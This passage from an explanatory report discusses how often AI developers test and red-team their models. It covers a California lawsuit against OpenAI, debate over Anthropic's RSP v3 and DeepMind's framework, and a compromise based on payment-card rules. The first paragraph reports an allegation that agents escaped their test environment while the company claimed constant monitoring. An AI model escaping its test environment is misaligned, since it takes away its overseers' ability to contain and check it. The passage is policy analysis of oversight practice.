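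California has sued OpenAI over related failures. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the claims are based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping their test environment, while assuring the public that it constantly controlled and monitored the tests. OpenAI replies that every major laboratory has the same problem and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled. If the state wins on the claim about assurances, a developer's public description of its testing could carry legal weight even where no law sets a retesting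 interval.

### Why developers want flexibility, and what critics answer

Anthropic argues against short intervals mainly from its own experience. Running evaluations every three months left its teams too little time to make them more thorough or improve the methods. Red team exercises involve the same trade-off. Anthropic adds that methods written into a policy can soon be out of date, and that fixed lists of controls have proved too rigid.

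OpenAI has a different reason, which is that it now releases models too often to run a full investigation each time. It relies instead on automated capability tests and occasional "deep dives" that check whether those tests can still be trusted. This is similar to combining partial and full tests at a plant, except that the plant has to fix the interval between full tests before it can calculate PFDavg.

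The third reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It has therefore separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends the change and writes that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

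Critics reply that people relied on the old promises. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic's plans for improving its safeguards are now fully subject to change, although the company will try not to make them less ambitious. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic itself calls these goals "no hard commitments", while accepting that falling short would reflect poorly on it. Google DeepMind faces a similar objection. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version is an improvement overall, but its governance section is thin and it still depends on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

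The developers' case is strongest for large exercises, since a rushed red team exercise that meets a deadline can be worse than a thorough one finished three days late. The case is much weaker for a daily check that the classifiers are running on every route. Such a check takes little staff time and doesn't go out of date when evaluation methods improve, so a developer could commit to it without the problems Anthropic describes.

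For the larger tests, the payment card standard offers a compromise. It lets organizations choose how often to perform certain controls, provided they document what they are protecting, which threats they face and why that frequency is enough, and review the analysis every year. An AI developer could set its red team interval on the same terms. To move from three months to six later, it would have to explain which of its assumptions had changed.
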